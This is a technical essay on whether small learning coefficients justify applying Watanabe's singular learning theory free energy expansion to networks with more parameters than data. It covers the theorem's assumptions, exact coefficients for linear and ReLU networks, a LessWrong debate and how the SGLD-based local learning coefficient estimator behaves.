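# Do small learning coefficients make Watanabe's free energy expansion valid for networks with more parameters than data?

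## What does Watanabe's free energy expansion say, and what does it hold fixed?

Singular learning theory is a branch of Bayesian statistics for models in which many different parameter settings give the same predictions. Neural networks are the best-known case. Sumio Watanabe developed the theory from the late 1990s on. Its central result is a formula for the free energy, a score for how well a model accounts for data. In classical statistics, this kind of score includes a penalty that grows with the number of parameters. Watanabe's formula replaces the parameter count with the learning coefficient, a geometric quantity that can be much smaller.

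Researchers now estimate a local version of this coefficient in trained networks to measure their complexity. Many of those networks have more parameters than training examples. But the formula describes a fixed model as the amount of data grows without limit, and it is not obvious what it implies for a network with a billion parameters and a million examples. Some people think the small measured coefficients justify using the formula anyway. To judge that argument, we need to state the formula exactly.

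### Free energy in regular and singular models

A statistical model is a family of probability distributions p(x|w), one for each parameter vector w in a set W of d-dimensional space. For a neural network, w lists the weights. The n data points X_1, …, X_n come independently from a true distribution q(x), and a prior density φ(w) says how plausible each parameter is before any data arrive. The sample loss is the average negative log-likelihood of the data,

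L_n(w) = −(1/n) Σ log p(X_i|w),

and the population loss L(w) is its expectation under q. For networks trained on squared error or cross-entropy, L_n is in essence the usual training loss. Let w0 be a parameter that minimises L, and write K(w) = L(w) − L(w0) for the excess population loss. If q itself belongs to the model, K(w) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from q to p(·|w), a standard measure of how badly one distribution stands in for another.

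The free energy is minus the log of the marginal likelihood:

F_n = −log ∫ p(X_1|w) ⋯ p(X_n|w) φ(w) dw.

The integral is the probability that the model assigns to the data, averaged over the prior. A low free energy means that the model and prior together predicted the data well, so statisticians use it to compare models. Information theorists interpret it as the length of a code for the data, as Watanabe (2024) notes in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics*.

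In the classical case the model is regular. Different parameters give different distributions, and the Fisher information matrix, which measures how fast the distribution changes as w moves, is positive definite, so a small step in any direction has an effect. K then looks like a bowl around a single w0. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives the short derivation. After n data points the posterior (the prior reweighted by fit) concentrates in a ball of radius about n^(−1/2). The prior volume of that ball is about n^(−d/2), and minus the log of the volume is (d/2) log n. Hence

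F_n = n·L_n(w0) + (d/2) log n + a remainder that stays bounded in probability.

In a regular model, each parameter adds (1/2) log n to the free energy. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) derive the same term from coding in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*. Rounding each of the d parameters to a grid of spacing about 1/√n lets them be described by a code of length (d/2) log n. This is also the penalty in the Bayesian information criterion, the standard tool for choosing between regular models.

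A model that fails either condition is singular. Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, lists neural networks, normal mixtures, reduced rank regressions and hidden Markov models as examples, and says that hierarchical layers or hidden variables generally make a model singular. Levine gives the example of a network in which one weight matrix has a column of zeros. The matching row of the matrix before it can then take any values without changing the output. The best parameters form a curve or a surface, which may cross itself, so the bowl picture no longer applies.

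### The learning coefficient and the multiplicity

What replaces the bowl is a statement about volume. Let V(ε) be the prior probability of the set of parameters with K(w) ≤ ε, that is, of the parameters that come within ε of the best possible loss. As ε goes to 0,

V(ε) ~ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

for some constant c > 0, a rational number λ > 0 and an integer m between 1 and d. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient and m is its multiplicity. Algebraic geometers know λ as the real log canonical threshold, or RLCT.

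If K(w) = w² on the interval from −1 to 1, then w² ≤ ε holds on an interval of length 2√ε, so λ = 1/2 and m = 1. This is the d = 1 case of a regular model, which in general has λ = d/2 and m = 1.

Now take K(a, b) = a²b² on the square where both coordinates run from −1 to 1. The loss vanishes on both axes, which cross at the origin. The condition a²b² ≤ ε picks out a cross-shaped region around them, whose area works out to 4√ε + 2√ε log(1/ε). For small ε the second term dominates, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. A regular model with two parameters would have λ = 1. The difference in volume is large: at ε = 0.0001 the cross covers 5.6 percent of the square, whereas the disc a² + b² ≤ ε covers less than 0.01 percent. (Even at that ε the term 4√ε, which the volume law drops, still makes up almost a fifth of the area. The law is a statement about the limit.)

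A second definition of λ makes it computable by hand in small cases. It uses the integral of K(w)^z against the prior, treated as a function of the complex number z. All the poles of this function lie on the negative real axis. The one nearest zero is at −λ, and its order is m. For K = w², the integral over the interval is 2/(2z + 1), which has a simple pole at −1/2. For K = a²b², the integral is the square of that, with a double pole at −1/2. Harder cases need a change of coordinates that turns K into a product of powers, and a 1964 theorem of Heisuke Hironaka guarantees that one exists. In a 2012 paper, Watanabe computes λ for a small neural network with K = (ab + c)² + a²b⁴. The network has λ = 3/4 and m = 1, whereas a regular model with the same three parameters would have λ = 3/2.

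*The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) explains λ in terms of bits. When m = 1, halving an already small tolerance ε shrinks the volume by a factor of 2^λ, so specifying a parameter that is twice as good takes about λ extra bits.

The learning coefficient λ depends on the true distribution q as well as the architecture, whereas d depends only on the architecture. This is because q determines where and how K vanishes. The prior can also affect λ. Watanabe points out in his 2024 review that Jeffreys' prior, which is zero at singularities, gives λ ≥ d/2 in singular models, so the λ log n penalty is no smaller than in a regular model with d parameters.

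### The theorem

Watanabe's theorem, in the form his 2012 paper gives it, is

F_n = n·L_n(w0) + λ log n − (m−1) log log n + R_n,

where R_n, the remainder, converges in distribution to some random variable as n goes to infinity. Most authors write O_p(1) in place of R_n.

A rough argument shows where the terms come from. After dividing out the factor for the fit at w0, the marginal likelihood is roughly the integral of exp(−nK(w)) over the prior. The integrand is near 1 where K is far below 1/n and near 0 where K is far above it, so the integral is about V(1/n), which is c n^(−λ) (log n)^(m−1). Minus its logarithm is λ log n − (m−1) log log n − log c. The remainder includes the constant −log c from the volume law and the effect of replacing K, a population average, with its noisy counterpart on n data points.

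The symbol O_p(1) means "bounded in probability". For any probability below 1, say 99 percent, there is a number M such that, for all large enough n, the remainder lies between −M and M with at least that probability. M does not grow with n, but it depends on the model, prior and true distribution, and the definition doesn't limit its size, so it could be 2 or 2 billion.

The same coefficient controls prediction. A Bayesian predicts the next data point by averaging p(x|w) over the posterior, and the generalization error G_n is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from q to that average. The predicted probability of the next point equals the ratio of two successive marginal likelihoods, so

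E[G_n] = E[F_{n+1}] − E[F_n] − S,

where S is the entropy of q. This identity is exact at every n, as Nagayasu and Watanabe (2023) stress in *Bayesian Free Energy of Deep ReLU Neural Network in Overparametrized Cases*. Put the expansion into it, and since λ log(n+1) − λ log n is about λ/n, the result for a true distribution inside the model is E[G_n] = λ/n + o(1/n), against d/(2n) for a regular model. The step is less innocent than it looks. Two bounded remainders can differ by much more than 1/n, so the λ/n law needs something beyond the free energy theorem, and Nagayasu and Watanabe attach the proviso that the generalization error has an asymptotic expansion in the first place.

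The law also concerns Bayesian prediction, which averages over the posterior, whereas gradient descent returns a single parameter. Muta and Imaizumi (2026), in *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models*, say that theory supports the coefficient only in the Bayesian setting, and that its link with generalization in ordinarily trained networks is an empirical finding.

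### The local version

Nobody can explore the whole parameter space of a large network, so researchers studying trained networks use a local learning coefficient, or LLC. Lau and colleagues take a local minimum w* of the population loss, draw a small closed ball around it in which no parameter has a lower loss, and apply the volume law inside the ball. The exponent in that law is the LLC, λ(w*), and it comes with a local multiplicity m(w*).

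In their example, K = w1²·w2⁴, the local learning coefficient varies between minima. The loss is zero on both axes. Near a point on the axis w2 = 0, away from the origin, K behaves like w2⁴ and the coefficient is 1/4. Near a point on the other axis, again away from the origin, K behaves like w1² and the coefficient is 1/2. At the origin it is 1/4. Furman and Lau (2024) state in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* that the global coefficient is the smallest of the local ones over all global minima. In this example, λ is therefore 1/4. According to Muta and Imaizumi, 2λ(w*) is at least the rank of the Hessian at w*, which is the number of independent directions in which the loss curves upward to second order.

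The free energy expansion carries over. Restrict the integral in F_n to the ball, and

F_n(ball) = n·L_n(w*) + λ(w*) log n − (m(w*)−1) log log n + O_p(1).

Lau and colleagues derive this under the hypotheses of the global theorem, plus the requirement that w* be at least as degenerate as any other minimiser in the ball. The logarithm of the ball's prior mass is part of the constant term. The local theorem is therefore as asymptotic as the global one. The local expansion justifies the usual estimator, which samples parameters near w* and measures how much the training loss rises.

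### What the theorem assumes

The parameter set W must be compact (closed and bounded), and its boundary must be defined by analytic functions (those that equal their Taylor series near every point). The prior must be the product of a smooth positive function and an analytic one. The log-likelihood ratio between w0 and w must be analytic in w.

The last of these excludes many real networks, because the ReLU function, max(0, t), has a kink at zero and so is not analytic. For deep ReLU networks, Nagayasu and Watanabe prove only an upper bound, E[F_n] ≤ nS + λ_ReLU log n + C, when a smaller ReLU network generated the data. If the inputs are bounded, λ_ReLU is half the number of parameters of that smaller network, however many layers the fitted network has. The theorem gives no value for C.

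The "relatively finite variance" condition concerns the log likelihood ratio f(x, w) = log p(x|w0) − log p(x|w), whose mean under q is K(w). It requires the mean of f² to be at most a constant times K(w). This means that when a parameter is nearly as good as w0 on average, its likelihood must also be close to that of w0 on individual data points. The condition holds automatically if q belongs to the model, or if w0 is unique and the Hessian there is positive definite.

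Watanabe's expansion fails when two best parameters give different distributions. *Asymptotic Behavior of Free Energy When Optimal Probability Distribution Is Not Unique* (Nagayasu and Watanabe, 2020) fits a single sigmoid unit to a target shaped like a flat-topped hill. The unit can match the left slope or the right slope but not both, and by symmetry the two fits are equally good on average. On any particular sample, one fits better by an amount of order √n in total log-likelihood, and the posterior concentrates on it. The average free energy then contains a term −μ√n, which for large n outweighs any term proportional to log n.

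Lau and colleagues note that the condition holds by construction when a network of the same kind generated the labels, but they say they do not know how reasonable it is for experiments on real data.

### What stays fixed while n grows

Only n varies in the theorem, so the architecture is the same at n = 100 and at n = 10^100. The statement in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (Troiani and Murfet, 2026) explicitly fixes the dimension d, the parameter set, the model, the true distribution and the prior, and λ and m are computed from these.

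For each fixed model, prior and true distribution, there is a sample size N beyond which the remainder is, with high probability, small compared with log n. N may depend on everything that is fixed, including the dimension d, and Watanabe's theorem gives no way to compute it. The theorem also does not establish the much stronger result, uniform in dimension, that a single N or a single bound M works for every d.

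N can be extremely large because log n grows slowly. Suppose λ = 100 and the remainder settles at around 1,000. At a million data points, λ log n is about 1,380, not much more than the remainder. The remainder falls to a tenth of λ log n only when n reaches e^100, or about 3 × 10^43.

Competition between regions of parameter space can also delay the point at which the expansion becomes accurate. Watanabe's 2024 review splits the prior into finitely many pieces and shows that, up to terms of order log log n, the free energy is the smallest of the values n·L(w_k) + λ_k log n, where w_k is the best parameter in piece k and λ_k is its coefficient. Suppose one piece contains the true optimum and has a coefficient of 50, while another has a loss higher by 0.001 and a coefficient of 10. The second piece gives the smaller value up to about 527,000 data points. At n = 100,000, the global expansion,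 which uses only the optimum's loss and coefficient, overshoots the free energy by about 360, and this calculation does not involve d. In this setting, Watanabe writes of deep learning that even a huge sample size "is far smaller than the infinity for the deep neural network".

The theorem fixes the network and lets n grow to infinity, so its limit describes the case where n is much larger than d, even if d starts out greater than n. Letting d grow along with n, as physicists do when they send the number of spins in a magnet to infinity, is a different limit and would need a different theorem. Watanabe says this limit is possible for a model that is linear in its parameters, but warns that it may not exist for layered networks with complex singularities. He lists the behaviour of these models at large scale as a problem for future study.

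The word "overparametrized" obscures this distinction because it is used in two senses. In the ReLU paper, Nagayasu and Watanabe call a model overparametrized when it is larger than the process that generated the data. Muta and Imaizumi use the word for models with more parameters than samples. A network with 1,000 weights that learns a 50-weight function from a million examples fits only the first definition, while a linear regression with 100 data points and 1,000 coefficients, all of them needed, fits only the second. Singular learning theory has many theorems about redundant models as n goes to infinity, which are easy to mistake for theorems about scarce data.

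## Why might a small learning coefficient be enough when parameters outnumber data?

Suppose a network with a million weights learns to sort ten thousand images into ten classes. The classical penalty, (d/2) log n, is about 4.6 million nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Guessing every label at random gives a total loss of only about 23,000 nats, so by the classical formula even a perfect fit could not justify the network. If its learning coefficient is 50, however, the penalty λ log n is only 461 nats, and a good enough fit would justify it. The classical formula isn't guaranteed to hold when d is larger than n, so its result is no reason to reject the network, but it isn't obvious that the singular formula is any more reliable here.

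### The argument and its missing premise

The case for using Watanabe's expansion anyway has four steps:

1. The complexity penalty in the expansion is λ log n. It contains λ where the classical penalty contains d/2.
2. In trained networks, λ is far smaller than d/2 and far smaller than n.
3. So a sample counts as large when n is large compared with λ, and by that standard these samples are large.
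4. So the expansion is approximately right for these networks, although d is larger than n.

Few people dispute the claim about the penalty. The blog post *Initial Quick Thoughts on Singular Learning Theory* (2025) explains that the theory replaces the number of parameters with a smaller number of "true parameters", which takes the model's symmetries into account. This description is loose, since 2λ need not be a whole number, but it conveys why people expect λ to play the role that d plays in classical statistics. More broadly, Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who applies the theory to deep learning, says in the podcast interview AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024) that the theory's hypotheses are weak enough for it to yield non-trivial results about neural networks, which some classical approaches have struggled to do.

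The "so" in step 3 is unjustified. A small λ makes the penalty small, but the remainder may still depend on d, so n/λ need not be the right measure of the whole formula's accuracy. The argument also needs λ to control the remainder. For instance, it would be enough if the remainder were at most Cλ with high probability, for some constant C that does not depend on d. The remainder would then be at most a fraction C/log n of the penalty. With C = 1, about 22,000 data points would bring that fraction below a tenth, regardless of the number of weights.

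It is easy to assume, without noticing, that n only needs to be large compared with the learning coefficient λ. In regular models λ equals d/2, so "n is large compared with d" and "n is large compared with λ" are the same condition up to a factor of two, and experience with these models can't show which condition matters. In singular models λ can be much smaller than d/2, so n can be large compared with λ without being large compared with d.

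### A model in which the argument works

In at least one family of models the missing premise is true. Split the parameters into a vector u with r coordinates and a vector v with the remaining d − r. Let K(w) = |u|², so that v has no effect on the loss at all, and put an independent standard normal prior on every coordinate. The integral from the rough derivation of Watanabe's theorem then splits into a product. The part over v is just the total mass of the prior, which is 1. Each coordinate of u contributes

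∫ exp(−nu²) · (2π)^(−1/2) exp(−u²/2) du = (1 + 2n)^(−1/2).

Multiplying the r factors and taking minus the logarithm gives

−log ∫ exp(−nK(w)) φ(w) dw = (r/2) log(1 + 2n),

which holds exactly, at every n and for every d.

This model has learning coefficient λ = r/2 and multiplicity 1. With r = 100 and n = 10,000, the exact penalty is 495 nats, while the approximation λ log n gives 461. The gap of about 35 nats equals λ log(2 + 1/n), so it is proportional to λ and does not depend on d. It falls below a tenth of λ log n at roughly a thousand data points, whatever r and d are.

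This calculation uses the population loss, while the free energy depends on a random sample. Adding the randomness doesn't bring d back. Suppose each data point is a list of r numbers with mean √2·u and independent normal noise of variance 1, and the true u is zero. This gives K = |u|² as before, and the Gaussian integral yields

F_n = n·L_n(w0) + (r/2) log(1 + 2n) − (n/(1 + 2n))·χ²,

where χ² is the sum of the squares of r independent standard normal variables. For r = 100 and n = 10,000, the last term is about 50, give or take 7. The free energy therefore exceeds n·L_n(w0) by about 445 nats, against the 461 that the expansion gives without its remainder.

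The asymptotic approximation is even more accurate for the generalization error than for the free energy. Putting this free energy into the identity for the generalization error gives an average error of 0.493 nats at r = 100 and n = 100, while the asymptotic law λ/n gives 0.5. The law is therefore off by 1.5 percent with only as many data points as effective parameters and a million additional idle parameters.

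The example shows that the expansion can hold when d is larger than n. But it is an easy case, because the idle parameters have no effect anywhere in the prior's range and are separate coordinates that one could delete. If each had even a slight effect, the answer could depend on d again. Real networks are rarely this simple. In the earlier example K = a²b², b has no effect when a is zero and a has no effect when b is zero, so neither coordinate is redundant everywhere.

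### Exact coefficients that ignore width

For some networks, mathematicians can check the claim that λ is far smaller than d/2 by computing λ exactly, without sampling. Most of the known cases are linear networks, which multiply the input by one weight matrix after another with no activation function in between. A linear network can only represent functions that a single matrix could, but it is a singular statistical model because many sets of matrices have the same product.

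Muta and Imaizumi analyse a linear network with two hidden layers whose target is the zero function. One way to produce zero is to set one of the three weight matrices to zero and make the other two as close to identity matrices as their shapes allow. This gives three minimisers, each with its own local learning coefficient. The last column of this table gives the coefficients for a network with 1,000 inputs, hidden layers of 500 and 100 units, and one output.

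| Matrix set to zero | Local learning coefficient | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Output matrix | outputs × last hidden width / 2 | 50 |
| Middle matrix | outputs × first hidden width / 2 | 250 |
| Input matrix | outputs × inputs / 2 | 500 |

The network has 550,100 weights, so d/2 is 275,050. With 10,000 data points, it has 55 times as many weights as data. At the minimiser where the output matrix is zero, there are 200 data points for each unit of λ.

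The proof that λ is 50 shows why the other weights do not add to it. Near that minimiser, signals that pass through the first two matrices still span all 100 dimensions of the last hidden layer. K therefore lies between two constant multiples of the sum of squares of the 100 output weights. Constant multiples do not change the exponent in the volume law, so λ is 100/2, as in the flat-direction model with r = 100. However, the resemblance holds only in a small neighbourhood, whose share of the prior can shrink exponentially with d. Minus the logarithm of that share is part of the remainder.

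The coefficient of 50 would double if the last hidden layer had 200 units instead of 100. The coefficient of 500 does not depend on the hidden widths, as long as each hidden layer is at least as wide as the output. The global λ is the smallest of the local coefficients, so it is at most 500 for every network in this family, even one with a million units in each hidden layer and more than a trillion weights.

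A general formula for linear networks of any depth appears in Aoyagi (2025), in *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory*, which also extends it to other outputs and activations. For the network above and the zero target it gives a global λ of 50, matching the smallest entry in the table. The formula simplifies when the rank ρ of the true input-output map equals the width of some layer. Then

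λ = (ρ·(inputs + outputs) − ρ²)/2, and m = 1,

so the hidden widths drop out altogether. With 1,000 inputs, one output and any nonzero linear target, ρ is 1 and λ is 500. An ordinary linear regression with 1,000 coefficients has exactly the same λ. In this sense the theory sees through the redundant parametrisation: half a million extra weights leave the coefficient where it was. Biases in the network add half the number of outputs, and that also agrees with ordinary regression, where an intercept adds one half.

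Networks in practical use have nonlinear activations, for which exact results are more limited. For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, Aoyagi divides the input space into regions on which the network is linear, sorts the hidden units into groups, and adds up one linear-network coefficient per group. Units that never activate drop out of the sum. With 1,000 inputs and one output, each group that contributes to the target adds 500.5 to λ, whether it contains one unit or fifty, even though fifty units have 50,100 weights. Extra width therefore doesn't increase λ when the new units join an existing group or stay inactive. But λ grows with the number of separate groups the target requires, so it can still be large for a complicated target.

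Classifiers usually end in a softmax, which turns a list of raw scores into probabilities. Adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Aoyagi proves that the coefficient depends only on the differences between each score and the first one, so a classifier with ten classes counts as a network with nine outputs. (The theorem measures error by squared distance between probabilities. As long as no probability gets close to zero, this is within constant factors of the Kullback–Leibler divergence near the optimum, so λ is the same.)

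This evidence supports the claim that λ can be tiny next to d/2, but it provides no information about the remainder. The gap matters when comparing networks of different depths. In a linear network with 100 units in every layer and a target of zero, λ is 5,000 with a single weight matrix. Aoyagi's formula gives smaller values as layers are added, until λ settles at 2,525 from a hundred matrices on. The paper concludes from such falling coefficients that the divergence between the true distribution of the data and the Bayesian marginal likelihood also falls with depth. But the formula used to reach that conclusion has an O_p(1) remainder, which might grow from one architecture to the next, and the argument lacks a premise that would rule out growth large enough to offset the fall in λ.

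In this family the premise is false, because the multiplicity m keeps growing with depth after λ has stopped changing. With a thousand matrices, the network has 10 million weights, λ = 2,525 and m = 90,001. At a million data points, λ log n − (m − 1) log log n is about 34,900 − 236,300, or roughly −201,000. These terms approximate minus the logarithm of an integral that averages numbers between 0 and 1, so the true value can't be negative. The remainder must therefore be at least 201,000, almost six times the λ log n penalty, even though λ is far below n and n is below d, as the argument requires.

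### The 2026 exchange on LessWrong

The argument came up in 2026 on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post, in the comments under *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory*. The post is mostly about a different limit, in which network width goes to infinity. One commenter asked whether singular learning theory had already explained why overparametrized networks generalize. On this view, simpler hypotheses take up more volume in parameter space, so training finds them first, and the learning coefficient replaces the parameter count as the measure of complexity.

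A reply sympathetic to the theory claimed only that it supplies a framework in which Bayesian learning with very large models need not generalize poorly. This claim is much weaker than the four-step argument, and the flat-direction model is enough to establish it. Showing that good generalization is possible doesn't explain why it happens, and Bayesian learning isn't gradient descent.

Another commenter objected that the theory studies the limit as the number of data points goes to infinity, which is "the opposite of overparametrized". The commenter also found this a strange setting for studying generalization, which is about guessing correctly after seeing only a little data.

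The reply was that it is inaccurate to call this a theory of the infinite limit. Nobody encounters the population loss in practice, but the same is true of the mean of any random variable, and statisticians don't usually describe theories about means as theories of infinite data. Most of the hard mathematics concerns the gap between the population loss and the loss on an actual sample. The expansion does take the sample size n to infinity, and at any given n the "lower order" terms might be larger than the leading ones. But the same is true of Laplace approximations, which estimate an integral from the behaviour of the integrand near its peak, and these are highly successful across applied mathematics. According to the reply, theory alone can't tell you when such expansions are valid, and "you have to actually do experiments."

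A comment under another post, *learning zero and what slt gets wrong about it*, helps separate two idealizations that get mixed up here. The first is using the population loss, and the second is letting n go to infinity so that the term with the learning coefficient dominates. The argument about means and random variables defends the first well, but the objection is to the second, where the defence relies on the comparison with Laplace approximations.

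The success of other asymptotic expansions shows that an asymptotic theorem can be useful at finite n, and the objector agreed that it would be strange to rule this out in principle. But that success is evidence about a new application only if the new application resembles the earlier ones. Many of the familiar successes involve a few variables and a large n, unlike a network with more weights than data. Pointing out that asymptotic expansions often work therefore doesn't address the effect of d.

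The objector then predicted that, in most reasonable cases of Bayesian learning with neural networks, correct generalization would begin with noticeably fewer data points than it takes for the supposedly lower-order terms to become smaller than the leading ones. The objector held this view weakly in general, fairly strongly for mildly overparametrized networks and strongly for the infinite-width limit, and invited the other side to record opposing predictions. If the prediction is right, the expansion may well become accurate eventually, but only after the interesting part of learning is over.

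A Bayesian learner's preference between two functions depends only on the difference between their free energies, so a remainder common to both cancels out. Suppose two regions of parameter space fit the data equally well and have learning coefficients of 40 and 50. At n = 10,000, the λ log n terms favour the first by 92 nats. Even if each region has a remainder of about a million nats, the comparison is still correct as long as the remainders differ by less than 92. Defenders who use the expansion only to compare solutions can therefore assume just that the differences between remainders are small, without assuming that λ governs the remainders themselves. Whether the differences are small enough in real networks is still an open question. With remainders that large, agreement to within 92 nats would be a remarkable coincidence unless something caused it.

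The prior is one reason to doubt that the remainder will automatically be small. The objector remarked that whether a wide network favours simple functions probably depends on how the prior's width scales with network size, and that a good theory should reflect this. But Aoyagi proves that λ and m are the same for every smooth prior that is positive at the optimum, so any influence of the prior's scale on what a network learns must come through the remainder. In the flat-direction model, shrinking the prior variance from 1 to 0.01 lowers the exact value at n = 10,000 from 495 nats to 265, while λ log n stays at 461.

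The argument has even more trouble with the objector's favourite form of Bayesian learning, which starts from the prior over networks and keeps only those whose outputs on the training inputs fall within a fixed tolerance of the labels. If the network can represent the target, all parameters close enough to a good solution are equally good, so the solutions fill a region with positive volume. The volume V(ε) then tends to a positive number instead of zero, which amounts to λ = 0. Every sample is infinitely large compared with that λ, but the free energy settles at minus the logarithm of the region's prior probability. That might be ten nats or ten million, and all of it is in the remainder. Watanabe's theorem doesn't cover this loss, because it is not analytic, but the example still shows that a small λ doesn't imply a small free energy.

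The objector seems right about the role of experiment. Besides running experiments, one can estimate the lower-order terms heuristically or work out particular cases in full. In the flat-direction model and the thousand-layer linear network, for example, a short calculation settles whether the expansion is accurate. Experiments on large networks are also difficult, because nobody can compute the free energy of such a network directly, and the objector suspected that the usual estimates of λ may be far from its true value.

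*SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, a post critical of how people apply the theory, says that guaranteeing the expansion may, in the worst case, require an amount of data exponential in some power of the number of parameters. But it also acknowledges that such worst cases often don't matter in practice when modelling complex systems, and that a finite, ordinary amount of data is enough. It recommends asking for which learning problems, and at what scales, the singular prediction describes what a Bayesian learner does, rather than assuming by default that ordinary amounts of data are enough.

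## How small are the coefficients measured in trained networks?

The second step of the argument is that λ is far below both d/2 and n in trained networks. Where no exact formula for λ is known, the evidence comes from sampling, mostly with an estimator that Lau and colleagues designed.

### How the estimator works

The estimator measures how much the training loss rises when random noise moves the weights away from their trained values w*.

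1. Record the training loss L_n(w*).
2. Define a tempered posterior around w*, with density proportional to exp(−nβL_n(w) − (γ/2)|w − w*|²). The first term favours weights with low loss. The second is a Gaussian pull towards w*, which replaces the small ball in the definition of the local learning coefficient. The inverse temperature β is normally 1/log n.
3. Draw samples by stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Each step computes the loss gradient on a random batch of m examples, moves the weights slightly downhill and slightly towards w*, and adds noise:

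Δw = −(ε/2)·[nβ∇L_m(w) + γ(w − w*)] + Gaussian noise of variance ε.

4. Throw away the early steps, called the burn-in, and average the loss over the rest.
5. Compute λ̂ = nβ·(average sampled L_n − L_n(w*)).

The choice β = 1/log n comes from Watanabe's *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*. At this β, the posterior average of n·L_n has the same leading terms as the free energy, so subtracting n·L_n(w*) and dividing by log n gives an estimate of λ.

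A single direction u with loss K = hu²/2 shows why this works. Without the pull, u has variance 1/(nβh) under the tempered posterior, so the loss rises by 1/(2nβ) on average. Multiplying by nβ gives 1/2 for any curvature h, so d such directions give d/2, the learning coefficient of a regular model with d parameters. A direction with loss u⁴ contributes 1/4, and a direction that doesn't affect the loss contributes nothing.

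### What the settings do to the answer

The pull and the finite length of the chain both change this result. If the gradients are exact and the steps small, then after T steps the same direction contributes

(1/2) · nβh/(nβh + γ) · (1 − exp(−ε(nβh + γ)T)).

The first fraction is the effect of the **pull strength** γ. A direction with h = γ/(nβ) gets half its proper weight, and flatter directions get less. Lau and colleagues recommend keeping γ between 1 and 10, because a strong pull can overwhelm the gradient of the loss. If the pull is too weak, the chain can move to a different region with lower loss, which lowers the estimate.

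Chain length matters because of the last factor. The chain starts at the bottom of the basin and the loss climbs from there, so stopping early gives too small an estimate. Lau and colleagues discard the first 90 percent of each chain in their linear-network and ResNet experiments. They warn that if the sampled loss is still rising, even slowly, the estimate can be significantly too low.

A small **step size** ε slows the climb, so the chain must be longer. A large ε causes the opposite error. In the quadratic example, the samples spread too widely, by a factor of 1/(1 − ε(nβh + γ)/4), and the chain diverges when ε(nβh + γ) reaches 4. The steepest direction in the network therefore limits the step size, while the flattest direction that matters determines how many steps the chain needs. As a check, Lau and colleagues compute the probability that an exact Langevin sampler would accept each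 step, and aim for an average of 0.9 to 0.95. A lower average means the steps are too large.

**Batch size** affects the noise in the gradients and in the average loss, which is usually computed from the same batches, but this seems to matter little. On a ReLU network with about 800 weights, Lau and colleagues compared SGLD on batches of 32 with a slower sampler that uses all the data and corrects its own numerical errors. The two agreed at every dataset size from 100 to 100,000. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) also reports a negligible effect over the batch sizes tried on a small transformer.

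In their language-model experiments, however, Hoogland and colleagues also use the batch size m to set the temperature. They set nβ to m/log m instead of n/log n, because a large n requires very small steps and very long chains. With batches of 100, nβ is about 22.

### The measured values

The table below compares the measurements. Lau and colleagues trained a ReLU network on the MNIST handwritten digits, the image classifier ResNet18 on the CIFAR-10 photographs, and a two-layer transformer on text. Hoogland and colleagues tracked a similar language model during training, and a small transformer that learns to do linear regression from examples in its input. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues studied Pythia, a family of open language models, in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*.

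The linear networks follow the size classes of a benchmark in *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025). For each class, the table gives the exact λ from Aoyagi's formula for one typical network, with layers of equal width and a target whose rank is a quarter of that width. "Graph" marks estimates that the papers plot. For Pythia, the ratios use 300 for "hundreds", and n is the number of sequences seen by step 90,000.

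| Network | d | n | λ̂ or exact λ | Ratio to d/2 | Ratio to n | d > n? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, 5 layers of width 140 | 98,000 | 1 million | 7,595 (exact) | 0.16 | 0.008 | No |
| Linear, 10 layers of width 320 | 1.02 million | 1 million | 38,240 (exact) | 0.075 | 0.038 | Barely |
| Linear, 10 layers of width 1,000 | 10 million | 1 million | 373,000 (exact) | 0.075 | 0.37 | Yes |
| Linear, 20 layers of width 2,200 | 96.8 million | 1 million | 1,773,000 (exact) | 0.037 | 1.8 | Yes |
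| ReLU network on MNIST | 1,863,690 | 60,000 | about 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.017 | Yes |
| ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 | about 11 million | 50,000 | graph | – | – | Yes |
| Two-layer language model | 3,355,016 | 5 million sequences | graph | – | – | No |
| Regression transformer | about 50,000 | 1,048,576 | graph | – | – | No |
| Pythia-31M | 31 million | 92 million sequences | hundreds | 0.00002 | 0.000003 | No |
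| Pythia-6.9B | 6.9 billion | 92 million sequences | hundreds | 0.0000001 | 0.000003 | In sequences only |

The MNIST network fits the argument best. It has 31 times as many weights as training images, but 60 images for each unit of λ̂. The estimate varied little over 80 training runs, but the settings could make it too low. With nβ ≈ 5,450, γ = 100, ε = 0.00001 and 400 steps, the formula above gives a direction of curvature 0.01 a contribution of 0.08 instead of 0.5. The data constrain this direction, because with 60,000 images, moving one unit along it raises the total loss by 300 nats. The size of the underestimate depends on how many such directions the network has.

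The larger linear networks don't fit the argument, because their coefficients are small compared with d/2 but not compared with n. When all layers have equal width, Aoyagi's formula gives a λ of at least a quarter of the width squared, which is at least a million for widths of 2,000 or more. About 40 percent of the widths in the benchmark's largest class are in that range.

The two-layer language model and the regression transformer have fewer parameters (d) than data points (n), so their coefficients, even if tiny, would not be evidence about networks with d > n.

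Lau and colleagues use their learning coefficient estimates for ResNet18 to compare training runs. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all gave lower estimates and higher test accuracy. They say they can't calibrate these estimates because nobody knows the true coefficients.

λ̂ also changes during training, so a single value can't fully describe an architecture. In the language model that Hoogland and colleagues tracked, λ̂ mostly rises, but it falls between steps 6,500 and 8,500, as the model starts to build a circuit for copying earlier patterns. In the regression transformer, it falls from about step 40,000 to step 320,000, while many normalization weights shrink to zero.

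### Sequences, tokens and the Pythia estimates

In a language model, n could count either tokens or context windows. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* defines the loss per token, but Watanabe's theorem needs independent data points, and neighbouring tokens are not independent. The paper therefore suggests treating each full context window as one data point.

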